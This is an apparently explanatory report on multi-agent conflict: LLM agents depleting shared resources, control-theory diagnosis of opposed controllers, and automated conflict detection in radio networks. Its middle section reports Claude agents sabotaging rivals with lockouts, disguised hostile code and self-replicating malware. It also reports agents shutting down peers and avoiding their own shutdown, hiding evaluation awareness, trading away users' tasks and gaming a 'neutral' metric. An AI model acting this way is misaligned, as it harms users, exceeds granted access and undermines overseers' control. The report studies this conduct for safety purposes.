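The change at 1.0 matches the fixed-harvest model, in which no steady stock exists once demand exceeds peak growth. In the scarcest condition, 29 of the 30 runs ended with the reserve effectively empty. An empty reserve does not regrow, and the agents did not refill it with their own surplus. Between 93 and 99 per cent of the electricity they had to buy from the grid came in the second half of the runs.

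Small savings would have made the reserve last. Demand exceeded peak regrowth by 1.83 kWh, or 0.46 kWh per agent, which was less than 5 per cent of each agent's night demand. Agents could switch off some of that demand or contribute surplus. A plan calculated for the whole group showed that the reserve could last.

Selfishness alone does not explain the depletion, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that self-interested users who valued each round 5 per cent less than the one before would have preserved the reserve in every condition. With a 10 per cent discount, the calculated shortfalls were 36 and 58 per cent in the two scarce conditions, close to the worst observed. The language models thus behaved like impatient users, though the researchers caution that poor planning or a weak grasp of regrowth could produce the same behaviour. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's average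 shortfall from 46 to 10 per cent but did not help the other two models.

### Groups of 4 and groups of 64

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied much larger groups by asking models for strategies instead of individual moves. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote strategies in words and then turned them into code. The researchers requested a selfish strategy in half the instructions and one that served the group in the other half. They could then run the programs in groups of up to 256 without calling the models again.

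In the 20-round resource game, a restrained user takes S/(2n), where S is the current stock and n is the number of users, and an intensive user takes twice as much. If everyone is restrained, the stock stays full. The regrowth rule implies that the stock settles at 44 per cent of capacity if a quarter of the users are always intensive, and dwindles to nothing if a third or more are. If everyone is intensive in the same round, they use up the stock in that round.

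Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of more successful peers. They scored welfare from 0 per cent for the worst possible total earnings to 100 per cent for the best. When users played in groups of 4, welfare settled around 91 per cent and 56 per cent of users kept the group-minded attitude. In groups of 64, welfare was 15 per cent and only 19 per cent of users were group-minded. The population kept fluctuating around these averages.

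Part of the reason is that a larger group spreads the damage across more users. Suppose one user is always intensive and the rest are always restrained. In a group of 4, over 20 rounds, that user earns about 15 per cent more than it would by holding back, and the other three each lose about 42 per cent. In a group of 64, it earns almost twice as much as it would by holding back, and each of the others loses less than 2 per cent. Overuse therefore brings the user a larger gain in the large group and is harder to notice. Willis and colleagues also point out that small groups sometimes consist entirely of group-minded users, who then do so well that others copy them.

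Gemini's strategies kept the stock productive in groups of 4, whatever the mix of attitudes. In a group of 64, its strategies reached only about 50 per cent of the possible welfare, even though all of them came from group-minded instructions.

### The capacity game

A network link has the same capacity in every period, however crowded it was in the last one, so overuse does no lasting damage. But each agent has to guess when the others will stay away. In the **capacity game**, N agents each choose whether to request one unit of a resource that can serve C of them. Economists call this the El Farol problem, after a bar that is enjoyable only when it is not too full, and physicists study a version called the minority game.

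When agents all predict demand in the same way, they act on the prediction together and make it wrong. Suppose 100 agents share a capacity of 50, and each makes a request only if the previous round had fewer than 50 requests. The number of requests then alternates between 0 and 100. If each agent decided by coin toss instead, the number would average 50 and usually stay within about 10 of that.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, express the effect as a formula. If each agent makes a request with probability p and any two agents' choices have a correlation of c, the variance of attendance is

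Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)c]

If 100 agents each toss a fair coin, the standard deviation of the number of heads is 5. A correlation of 0.1 between each pair of tosses raises it to 16.5, and a correlation of 1 raises it to 50.

One study tested groups of three or four language models in 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds. An agent scored +1 if it requested a unit and there was room, or if it stayed away and there was not. Otherwise it scored −1. Agents knew the group size N and the capacity C and saw recent attendance, but could not communicate. With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and smaller models did so in 53.8 per cent. If each agent independently requested a unit with probability C/N, here one half, the group would overload the resource in 31.25 per cent of rounds.

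Correlation between requests cannot fully explain the overloads, because the larger models asked too often on average. An overload means that at least three agents made a request, so overloads in 72.5 per cent of rounds put average attendance at 2.2 or more, above the capacity of two.

The scoring rule encourages this, because it also penalises an agent for staying away when there was room. In the equilibrium where all four agents choose at random and none can gain by changing its own probability, each makes a request about 65 per cent of the time, and overloads occur in about 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models were therefore close to the equilibrium prediction, and only the larger ones did clearly worse. Mori and Johnson chose the coin toss as a safety standard and acknowledge that it does not maximise the agents' payoffs. They also warn that the large-model and small-model runs differed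 in other ways, such as the personalities assigned in the prompts.

Those personalities strongly affected how often the agents overloaded the resource. With three agents and a capacity of one, groups of cautious agents overloaded it in 25 per cent of rounds, about the same as the random standard of 25.9 per cent. Groups told to expect that patterns would continue overloaded it in 81 per cent of rounds, and groups of optimists in 89 per cent. Nearly all the optimists made a request in nearly every round, so their choices showed little correlation and the resource was constantly crowded, without the alternation that the theory describes. Mori and Johnson describe the groups told to do the opposite of everyone else as oscillating, with overloads in 70 per cent of rounds.

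### Why some groups hold back

| Experiment | Agents and rounds | What agents learn about one another | End state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yao and colleagues, two players | 2 agents, 10 rounds | each other's past actions | joint optimum, abandoned near the end |
| Piatti and colleagues | 5 agents, up to 12 rounds | individual harvests and open discussion | sustained in 8 of 15 runs for the best model, usually collapse for the rest |
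| Rehm, without laws | 5 agents, up to 12 rounds | open discussion | lasted to the end in 72.5% of runs, or 20% when capacity shrank |
| Willis and colleagues, resource game with imitation | groups of 4 or 64, 20 rounds | number of restrained users in the last round | high welfare in small groups, low in large ones |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | 4 agents, 24 rounds | nothing directly, only the reserve's state | steady when regrowth covered demand, otherwise depleted |
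| Mori and Johnson | 3 or 4 agents, 30 to 100 rounds | total attendance | mostly persistent overload |

These experiments differ too much to compare their success rates directly. Changes within a single experiment are better evidence. For example, under the same instructions, GPT-5.4-mini preserved the energy reserve when regrowth was fast and drained it when regrowth was slow.

Instructions had some of the largest effects. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues told agents how much each could take before the stock would shrink if everyone did the same. This lengthened survival by an average of four months. They describe this as moral reasoning ("what if everybody does that?"), but the message also gave agents the sustainable catch, so they no longer had to work it out. The energy agents received only a general warning that heavy use could reduce future capacity, and they still drained the reserve.

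Communication helped where researchers tested it. The four most successful GovSim models overused the resource by about 22 per cent more without discussion than with it. In most of their conversations, they agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable catch.

In Yao and colleagues' games, agents in larger groups cooperated when they could see each agent's action, but behaved erratically when they saw only the total. The total is enough for an agent to calculate its own earnings, but it does not show who took too much, so the agent cannot reciprocate another agent's restraint or punish only the one that broke the pattern. The energy agents had even less information, since they saw neither one another's requests nor a record of earlier rounds.

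A longer game does not by itself produce cooperation. The agents sharing capacity had up to 100 rounds of feedback and still crowded the resource. A known final round can undo restraint, as it did in the Cournot game, but it cannot explain the drained energy reserve. The agents drawing on that reserve did not know when the run would end, and in the scarcest condition the reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7 of 24.

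The end states also differ in how easily a group could leave them. Crowding in the capacity game would stop in the first round that enough agents stayed away. A low stock under a proportional harvest would recover over several years if users took smaller shares. An empty energy reserve would need new contributions from the agents that had drained it. A GovSim lake with fewer than 5 tons of fish never recovers, whatever the agents do.

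## Language-model agents given incompatible tasks on one system

When agents share a computer, the commands that let them change the system can also let them shut one another out. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents with incompatible tasks acted against one another as well as on the system they shared. Anthropic tested only its own Claude language models.

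### Three agents and one backend

In the experiment, researchers told three copies of one Claude model to migrate the same Python backend, the part of an online service that runs on a server. One copy had to migrate it to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. Migrating a backend to another language means rewriting its code and replacing the running version with the new one.

Each agent worked on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and the backend ran on a fourth. At the start, no agent knew the others existed. According to *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post from three days after the publication, the agents had no built-in way to message each other, and the researchers had given them root access (full administrative control of a machine). An agent with root access to the server could change the backend and decide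 who else could use the server.

Anthropic tested each model in 120 four-hour runs. Business Insider, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage*, lists six models: Sonnet 4.6 and 5, Opus 4.6 and 4.8, and Mythos Preview and 5. That makes 720 runs. Anthropic reports no runs with two agents, fewer permissions or a message channel, so the results can show differences between models but not which features of the setup led to the conflict.

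### How the conflict escalated

The agents' tasks were enough to make them interfere with one another, even without hostility. If the Rust agent deployed its version, it would replace whatever the Go agent had installed. The Go agent would then find its work gone and reinstall it, undoing the Rust agent's work.

Anthropic found that agents of every model quickly treated such setbacks as deliberate obstruction. They began to protect their own work and sabotage their rivals'. They cut off rivals' access to the server, repeatedly shut down rivals' programs, and disguised hostile code as something harmless or as another agent's work. Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating malware.

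Before acting, some agents reasoned in writing about the harm they might cause. A Mythos Preview agent noted that removing its rivals' access would be "potentially harmful to real colleagues" and weighed this against the prospect of an endless conflict that left the service unusable.

Anthropic describes the conflict as consistent, but gives no figures for how often agents inferred hostility, interfered with one another or told their users what they had done. VentureBeat's *Three Claude agents given conflicting orders sabotaged each other* claims in its headline that the agents did not tell users. This is doubtful as a general claim, because Anthropic describes many runs in which agents recorded their own bad behaviour in writing and asked for a human to intervene.

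### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorts the runs into four outcomes, which only partly separate the possible end states.

| Anthropic's category | What it requires | End state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force | one agent locks the others out | one agent's victory |
| Passivity | all but one agent refuse to take part | one agent's victory by default |
| Truce | all agents agree to a resolution, by standing down or in another way | negotiated settlement |
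| Not settled | none of these within four hours | lasting stalemate or continuing conflict |

The paper does not give enough information to classify every run, because its last category covers both stalemates, in which the agents block one another and the backend stays the same, and continuing conflicts, in which the backend keeps changing. Some of the unsettled runs might also have ended if they had continued for a fifth hour.

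Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 settled about 60 per cent of their runs by force, according to Business Insider as quoted by Slashdot, and Anthropic reports that dozens of their runs remained unresolved. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

Anthropic's text gives no exact rates for the other models. A reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, ranks Sonnet 5 second to Mythos 5 for truces. If that is right, Sonnet 5 did better than Mythos Preview, which belongs to a more capable class of model. Anthropic concludes that models that are good at carrying out tasks are not necessarily good at coordinating, and that capable models can resort to force sooner.

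The 98 per cent figure is based on how runs ended and does not measure how peaceful they were. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counts these runs as truces.

Anthropic attributes the behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to a recurring failure to consider other agents' goals. It argues that agents that recognised a clash of instructions could stop escalating. This explanation fits the excerpts it published, but the models also differ in many other ways. A more direct test would be to tell some agents at the start that the others had conflicting instructions.

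### What a truce gave the users

At most one of the three migrations could succeed, so a truce could not give every user what they had asked for, but it could limit the damage and return the decision to people. In many of the successful runs, agents apologized in shared files or in the notes attached to code changes, removed their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked for human help. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers "have behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself.

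If all three agents stood down early enough, the backend might have stayed in Python. Like the room at 21 degrees, that result would be no agent's target, but opposing efforts would not be holding it in place. Anthropic does not report which language the backend ended up in.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict with a tournament, agreeing to compare how well the application performed in each language and keep the winner. The Rust agent's reasoning shows that it expected Rust to win and looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others. It called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to look as if it were shopping for a favourable metric. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and abandoned their tasks.

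*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* objects that a settlement like this fails two of the three users, because their agents bargained away tasks that were not theirs to give up. This is a good objection, since the tournament had the same result for the backend as a lockout would have had, with one agent's language replacing the other two. The losing agents kept their access and consented, but nothing in the publication suggests that their users did. The choice of measure also matters, because judging by speed could produce a different winner than judging by how easily the owners could maintain the code.

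An agent that removes its own hostile code gives up an advantage, as in the disarmament that Conitzer and Oesterheld propose. But their disarmament has to be hard to reverse, and an agent that still had root access could have started again at any time.

### Acting on a rival instead of the variable

This conflict differs from the one between the climate agents in two ways. The first is that the tasks had no intermediate value. A temperature of 22 degrees is halfway between 20 and 24, but no language is halfway between Rust and Go. A backend can be written in a mix of languages, but that would have completed none of the tasks.

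Each agent's tolerance band contained a single value, and no two agents accepted the same one. The backend could only switch back and forth, like the resource blocks that incompatible programs compete for on a mobile network, until an agent stopped or lost access.

The other difference is that these agents could act on their rivals directly. The climate agents can't reach each other's controls and affect each other only through the air. In another Anthropic experiment, agents competed for limited bandwidth in a job queue, and the reported damage came from crowding the resource itself. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

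A lockout reduces a rival's gain to zero. The room shows what that can be worth. Suppose both climate agents have gains of 10 and the weight on effort is 0.1, as in the earlier game, but one agent can switch the other off:

| | Temperature | Cost to agent 1 | Cost to agent 2 | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both agents run | 21.43 | 22.4 | 72.7 | 95.2 |
| Agent 1 disables agent 2 | 19.09 | 9.1 | 24.1 | 33.2 |
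| Agent 2 disables agent 1 | 22.73 | 7.4 | 17.8 | 25.3 |

Each agent benefits from disabling the other, and even the disabled agent ends up better off, as it does with disarmament. This resembles the Mythos Preview agent's argument that a lockout could be better than an endless conflict.

The argument is weaker for the migration. A disabled climate agent still gets a temperature within five degrees of its target, but a Go agent that loses access gets none of the migration it wanted. The table also omits the harm caused by the lockout itself, such as an owner losing the use of an account.

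Disabling a rival can backfire if the rival also does something useful. With gains of 4 and 5, if agent 1 switched agent 2 off, the room would fall from 21 degrees to 18 and agent 1's error would grow from one degree to two, because agent 1 needs some of the heat it is trying to cancel. The migration agents had no such reason for restraint, because a rival's Go code contributed nothing to a Rust backend.

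Acting on rivals also changes what decides the winner. When integral climate agents escalate, the one that reaches its output limit first usually loses. On the server, an agent could win by removing its rival's access first, because the rival could not respond and the advantage would last without further action. The settling-value formula takes the gains as given, so it cannot be used to predict which agent will lose access.

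### Conflicts outside the experiment

Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but does not describe the case. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes an unplanned conflict between Mythos 5 agents working on mathematics problems. A setup fault sometimes started several of them in the same working directory, with shared files and a shared request limit. Many of them shut down the agents they were sharing with and took steps to avoid being shut down themselves.

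Anthropic had observed only one instance of this behaviour, which does not show how common such conflicts are. It is still important evidence, because sharing files and a request limit was enough to bring these agents into conflict, even though nobody had given them incompatible targets.

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a February 2026 deployment in which six agents ran for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. Its summary reports serious failures, including the disclosure of private information and the spread of unsafe practices from one agent to another, but no contest between agents over one shared state. The deployment offers limited evidence about such contests because its design made them unlikely. Each agent had its own virtual machine and storage, and people started most of the agents' actions.

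Agents acting for different users can also interfere with each other during everyday tasks. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated environments where agents shared resources such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. The comparison between two climate agents and a single controller showed the same pattern, although the causes may differ.

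Some of these agents overrode other users' requests, some made unsupported claims about other people, and others stalled as the teams grew. Different remedies worked for different tasks. When agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results. For group orders, blocking each agent from ordering until it had read its messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning them did.

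### What a constructed test can establish

The migration experiment shows that several Claude models can escalate from a clash of instructions to sabotage when they have the means, though outcomes vary greatly between models. With 120 runs per model, chance would move a rate of 98 per cent by only a few points. It is less certain that the rate would hold in a different setup.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* notes that the researchers deliberately assigned the contradictory tasks and granted root access, and argues that both conditions rarely occur together in normal use. The experiment can therefore show what happens once a conflict has started, but not how often conflicts start. The post also criticises Anthropic for publishing no formal paper, appendix or code, which makes the results hard to check.

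Its claim about normal use is a judgement, and it gives no data to support it. The accidental conflict between the mathematics agents shows that a faulty setup can unintentionally put agents in competition. Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the post, but it concedes in its own publication that agents in real use will have more varied backgrounds and probably will not all be Claude models.

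The truce rate may partly reflect the use of copies of one model, which tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch, a separate line of work on the code. Three Mythos 5 agents may therefore have become conciliatory together. A truce needs every agent to agree, so a single Opus 4.6 agent in the group might have refused one, or locked out the other two before they could propose it. Anthropic reports no runs with mixed models.

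Mythos 5 might also behave differently outside a test. In the system card that describes the mathematics agents, Anthropic (2026) reports that the model shows significant rates of evaluation awareness (recognising signs that it is being tested) and does not always mention this in its reasoning. Anthropic gives no figures for this awareness in the migration runs, so its effect on the number of truces is unknown.

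Few other published tests could fill these gaps. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson finds hardly any multi-agent evaluations in the system cards that developers publish with their models. He also considers it difficult to train agents to avoid such conflicts. Agents that readily defer to a group may abandon their users' tasks or collude, while agents trained to resist exploitation may persist in their goals and be harder to correct. Both problems appeared in the migration runs, where some agents conceded the tournament and others never stopped fighting.

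Security specialists have focused on permissions instead. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, the researcher Jeremiah Fowler recommends giving agents only the access a task requires and having people approve sensitive actions. Without root access, it would have been much harder for the migration agents to lock one another out. But any agent that could still install its own version could also replace a rival's, so the backend might have kept switching languages until someone with authority over all three tasks chose one.

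## How a conflict between agents is detected and traced

An outsider has little reason to suspect a conflict when two climate agents with different targets control the same room. With gains of 10 and targets of 20 and 24 degrees, the agents together act like one virtual controller with a gain of 20 and a target of 22. They hold the room at 21.43 degrees, and when a cold night lowers the uncontrolled temperature by 5 degrees, the room cools by only 0.24. An outsider who knows the uncontrolled temperature but can't see each agent's output would infer that the room has a single controller.

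The outsider would infer the same controller if the targets were 18 and 26, or any other pair with an average of 22. The temperature and its response to the cold night would be the same, and only the agents' effort would differ. With targets of 18 and 26, agent 1 cools by 34.3 units and agent 2 heats by 45.7, for a total output of 80 units, twice the total for targets of 20 and 24.

### The test for the controlled variable

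Researchers in perceptual control theory have a standard test for whether something is controlling a variable. They predict how far a disturbance would move the variable if nothing opposed it, then apply the disturbance. If the variable moves much less than predicted, something is cancelling the disturbance. The test follows from the theory's definition of control. *Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) defines control as bringing a variable to a chosen state and keeping it there despite disturbances.

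The agents in the room cancel about 95 per cent of the 5-degree drop, so the test correctly shows that the temperature is under control. It can't show that the agents are in conflict, because a single agent with a gain of 20 would cancel just as much.

Repeating the test with either agent switched off shows that there are at least two controllers. The room cools by 0.45 degrees on the cold night whichever agent is off, so the remaining agent still cancels most of the drop. But the test still doesn't show whether the agents disagree, because two agents that both had a target of 22 would produce the same figures.

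### Control blindness

Watching what an agent does can be just as misleading. Willett and colleagues showed viewers a 32-second video of two people whose pens were joined by knotted rubber bands. The person on the right drew freely on a whiteboard. The person on the left had been told to keep the knot over a dot, and did so by moving their own pen in the opposite direction to the other person's. The viewers had to guess what the person on the left had been told to do.

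None of the 102 visitors who watched the video at university open days correctly identified what the person on the left was doing. Many thought that the person was drawing something, copying the other person or doing the opposite. In an online version, 26 of the 203 people (13 per cent) who had not seen the demonstration before answered correctly. Willett and colleagues call this failure "control blindness". The viewers noticed the moving pen but missed the knot, which hardly moved because the person was controlling it.

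Asking people to watch the knot made almost no difference. Five of the 40 viewers asked to do this answered correctly, compared with four of the 39 told to watch the pen. However, the first group rated the time they spent looking at the knot at only 4.8 out of 10 on average, so this was a weak test of whether close attention would help. All three studies also used the same short video.

Some viewers thought the person on the left was trying to stop the other from drawing. An observer of the climate agents could make a similar mistake. If someone raises agent 2's target, agent 2 heats the room more and agent 1 responds by cooling it more. Agent 1 has no information about agent 2, but its response looks like an attempt to thwart agent 2. The Claude agents in Anthropic's migration experiment also treated setbacks as deliberate obstruction, though a rival doing only its own task could have caused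 them.

Willett and colleagues recovered the person's real goal by fitting a control model to the pen movements. The model works like a pair of proportional climate agents that adjust gradually, one for each direction on the whiteboard. Its simulated movements correlated at 0.98 with the real ones. The best-fitting target was slightly away from the dot. The researchers attribute this to the person's viewing angle, so the fitted target is where the dot appeared to the person.

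The same method works on the room if the observer can measure each agent's output separately. On the cold night, agent 1's cooling falls from 14.3 units to 11.9 as the temperature falls from 21.43 degrees to 21.19. Dividing the change in cooling by the change in temperature gives a gain of 10, and with that gain only a target of 20 fits both readings. Agent 2's outputs give a target of 24 in the same way. If the observer has only the combined output, the calculation gives the virtual controller again, with a gain of 20 and a target of 22.

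The calculation needs precise readings, because the temperature changes by only a quarter of a degree. A thermometer that shows whole degrees would read 21 both times.

### A diagnostic procedure

An operator who can measure the agents' outputs and change their settings can detect and trace a conflict without fitting a model. The steps below begin with the ones that don't interfere with the system.

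1. List everything that can change the variable. For a server, this means every account with permission to write to it. For the room, it includes a heater next door if the door is open.
2. Measure each agent's output separately, ignore the signs, and compare the total with the net effect. The agents produce 40 units of output, but the room is only 11.4 degrees warmer than it would be without them. The other 28.6 units are heating and cooling that cancel out, 14.3 of each.
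3. Look for lasting errors of opposite sign. Agent 1's error is −1.43 degrees and agent 2's is +2.57.
4. Raise one agent's target by a degree. The room warms by 0.48 degrees. A single controller with a gain of 20 would have warmed it by 0.95, so this agent has about half of the influence on the temperature.
5. Switch off one agent at a time and let the room settle. It moves to 22.73 degrees without agent 1 and to 19.09 without agent 2.

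In the third step, the operator should use each agent's own reading. In the earlier example of two agents with the same target but faulty thermometers, an operator using an accurate third thermometer would calculate an error of +0.57 for both, even though the agents work against each other as hard as they do with targets of 20 and 24.

The results are easier to interpret next to those for two agents that agree. Both pairs below have gains of 10 and hold the room at 21.43 degrees.

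| Check | Targets of 20 and 24 | Both targets 22 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total output and net effect | 40 and 11.4 | 11.4 and 11.4 |
| Errors of agents 1 and 2 | −1.43 and +2.57 | +0.57 and +0.57 |
| Agent 1's target raised by 1 degree | room warms by 0.48 | room warms by 0.48 |
| Agent 1 switched off | 22.73 degrees | 20.91 degrees |
| Agent 2 switched off | 19.09 degrees | 20.91 degrees |

An operator can measure an agent's influence by raising its target and observing the temperature, but the temperature responds in the same way whether or not the agents agree. The agents' outputs respond differently when they conflict. When the targets are 20 and 24, raising agent 1's target brings it closer to agent 2's and cuts the total output from 40 units to 30, while raising agent 2's target increases the total to 50. The operator can therefore tell which agent is pushing which way without switching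 anything off.

Switching off one agent at a time gives the clearest result. The room warms when a cooling agent stops and cools when a heating agent stops. If it cools whichever agent is switched off, both agents were heating, even if their targets differ. For example, with gains of 1 and targets of 20 and 24 degrees, the room falls from 18 degrees to 17 without agent 1 and to 15 without agent 2.

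Suddenly switching off an agent can also do damage. After 12 hours of conflict, integral agents hold the room at 22 degrees with 18 units of cooling and 30 of heating. If the cooling were suddenly switched off, the room would heat up to 40 degrees before agent 2 had time to respond. The longer the conflict has lasted, the bigger the jump, so it is safer to reduce an agent's output gradually. With integral agents, the operator may not need to switch one off, because measuring the outputs twice, an hour apart, would show them moving away from each other while the temperature stayed the same.

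All five steps assume that agents behave the same way during a test as at other times, which may not be true of learned agents.

### Other reasons why a variable may be stuck

A variable can stay at an unwanted value without a conflict between agents. The table compares conflict with four other explanations, using a draught that lowers the uncontrolled temperature by one degree.

| Explanation | Effect of the draught | What sets it apart |
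| --- | --- | --- |
| Two opposed agents, gains of 10 | room cools by 0.05 degrees | total output is much larger than the net effect |
| One controller doing its job, gain of 20 | room cools by 0.05 degrees | total output equals the net effect, and the room stays close to the controller's target |
| Saturation of a single agent | room cools by 1 degree | the agent's output is at its limit and does not change |
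| Weak control by a single agent, gain of 4 | room cools by 0.2 degrees | output changes, and a higher gain brings the room closer to the target |
| Agents acting on outdated readings | depends on timing | the problem stops when agents take turns and read the variable again before acting |

If one controller is working correctly, the complaint is about its target. Someone may have set the target to 22 degrees last winter and forgotten about it.

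Two of these explanations can be true at once. In the earlier example where integral agents reached limits of 30 units of cooling and 43 of heating, the room was stuck at 23 degrees and a draught changed its temperature by the full amount. Comparing the total output of 73 units with the net effect of 13 shows that the heater is large enough and the cooling is the problem, whereas the draught's effect alone would suggest an undersized heater. A bigger heater would bring the room to agent 2's target but waste even more energy.

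Weak control and conflict also look alike, because both leave a lasting error. Raising the gain distinguishes them, since it nearly removes a single agent's error but not the errors of two opposed agents.

### Agents acting on outdated readings

Agents with the same target can also appear to be in conflict if their information is out of date. Suppose two climate agents both have a target of 22 degrees, and each tries to correct the whole error by itself. They read 18 degrees at the same moment and each adds 4 degrees, so the room goes to 26. Each then removes 4 degrees, and the room returns to 18. Each agent's correction seems to spoil the other's, but their errors always have the same sign. If they took turns, agent 1 would bring the room to 22 and agent 2 would not need to change it.

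In *Position*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that many failures of cooperating language-model agents are of this kind. In their main example, agent A reads a file of shared functions and starts writing a program that uses one of them. Meanwhile, agent B renames that function. Agent A then saves a program that calls the old name, and the program fails even though each agent did its own task correctly. Database engineers call this a "stale read".

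In a related fault, the "lost update", two agents read the same version of a file and change different parts of it. The agent that saves last overwrites the other's work without either noticing. To an observer, this looks much like one agent deliberately undoing the other's changes.

These faults are old, but language models make them more likely. A model may take seconds or minutes to decide what to do, while saving a file takes milliseconds. Other agents can therefore change the file several times after one agent reads it and before that agent acts.

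Yang and colleagues cite a test by Geng and Neubig in which coding agents scored 63.3 per cent when each worked on a separate copy and the system checked their changes before merging them. Agents that shared one workspace scored 55.5 per cent, slightly below the 57.2 per cent of a single agent. This suggests that interference caused some of the failures. Yang and colleagues' broader estimates are less convincing because they reinterpret failure categories from other studies. For example, one study classed 36.9 per cent of failures as misalignment between agents, and Yang and colleagues attribute these to stale reads and inconsistent data.

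Yang and colleagues say that current tools make it extremely difficult to tell whether an individual failure came from a timing fault, poor coordination or a model's own mistake. They suggest that an external monitor could check the record of what each agent read and wrote. This record would show whether the file had changed after an agent read it and before the agent acted.

Running the tasks one after another is a simpler check. Renaming a function and writing a program that uses it can both succeed in either order, as long as the second agent reads the current file. But if one user wants a backend migrated to Rust and another wants it migrated to Go, neither order can satisfy both, because the tasks are incompatible. The check needs several runs, since a language model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

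*CoAgent* (2026) describes a system that lets agents work at the same time and notifies an agent when another's action may have invalidated its information. The notified agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected steps. In ten workloads where agents competed for the same data, correctness stayed within 5 per cent of running the agents in sequence, and the work finished 1.4 times as fast. In 5 per cent of trials, a low-cost model misjudged whether a notification was relevant. Such a system would not settle the migration conflict, because the Rust agent would learn sooner that Go had replaced its work but would still have Rust as its target.

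### Automated detection in radio networks

Mobile network operators can't run the whole procedure by hand for every combination of control programs. *Conflict Detection in AI-RAN* (Santos, Zolghadr and colleagues, 2026) divides automated detection into three stages. A detector first learns which network settings affect which measures of performance. It then draws a graph linking programs, settings and measures, and finally searches the graph for patterns that indicate a conflict, such as two programs that can change the same setting.

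The links between programs and settings are easy to find because a program has to request access to a setting before changing it. Finding them completes the first step of the diagnostic procedure for direct conflicts. The links between settings and performance are harder to find because they may appear only under certain conditions. Engineers had to supply these links to early detectors. When a measure left its normal range, these detectors attributed the problem to the most recent change to a setting that affected it. When two programs keep reversing each other's changes, either could have made the most recent one.

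#### Testing programs one at a time

*PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that tests each program alone in a simulated or emulated network before the operator installs it. The system records how often the program chooses each setting and the resulting performance. It then compares the records of two programs using two distance measures, each running from 0 for identical behaviour to 1.

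The first measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K–S) distance. Each program has a curve showing how often it assigns a given number of resource blocks or fewer, and the K–S distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. It is good at detecting that two programs behave differently, but it hardly distinguishes a moderate difference from a large one. In one comparison, it was 0.98 for a pair with a moderate difference and 1.00 for one with a large difference. The second measure, based on the area between the curves, was 0.49 and 0.81 for the same pairs. PACIFISTA uses the second measure to rate how severe a conflict will be.

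The researchers tested the system on an emulated network with one base station and six phones. They ran a reference program alone and together with other programs. With the program most similar to the reference, rated 0.21 for severity, throughput for the broadband phones fell by 16.4 per cent compared with the reference program alone. With the least similar program, rated 0.59, it fell by 31.8 per cent. An operator who allowed ratings up to 0.25 would have accepted the first combination and rejected the second.

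The rating therefore ranked these combinations correctly. This is useful evidence, but weaker than a count of the conflicts the system finds and misses. The rating also applies only to the conditions of the test. For example, the same two very different programs had almost no effect on devices that received little data, because even a small allocation was enough for those devices. Any inaccuracy in the simulated network carries over into the rating.

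Testing each program alone, which resembles the last step of the diagnostic procedure, can miss the waste that a conflict causes. In the room example, agent 1 alone holds the temperature at 19.09 degrees and agent 2 alone holds it at 22.73, so comparing the two would correctly reveal a difference. But agent 1 heats the room by 9.1 units when it runs alone, so its record would contain no cooling and no sign that the pair would waste 28.6 units of output.

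The comparison can also raise false alarms. Two agents with gains of 1 would hold the room at 15 and 17 degrees when each is tested alone, which counts as a clear difference, but both heat the room when they run together. Zolghadr and colleagues similarly object that current detectors flag programs that share a setting even when their tolerance bands overlap.

#### Predicting the effect on performance

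Brach del Prever and colleagues later used such records to make predictions weighted by how often each program acts. They tested an energy program and a throughput program with three timing combinations. The K–S distance between predicted and measured values ranged from 0.08 to 0.17 for throughput and from 0.21 to 0.45 for resource blocks.

The two programs chose very different allocations, with a K–S distance of 0.99, but the distance between the throughputs they achieved when each ran alone was only 0.34. Much of the disagreement did not show up in throughput because traffic was light. An operator who monitored only throughput could miss a conflict that becomes serious when demand rises.

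The method would fail for the climate agents because they react strongly to each other's effects. Agent 1 switches from heating to cooling when agent 2 is present.

#### Learning the links from data

Zolghadr and Santos (2024), in *Learning and Reconstructing Conflicts in O-RAN*, introduced a method that learns the hidden links from network data, so engineers don't have to list them. Santos and colleagues later developed a faster version that represents each setting and performance measure as a point in a shared space. Training moves linked points closer together, and another calculation keeps only the strongest links without a manually chosen cut-off.

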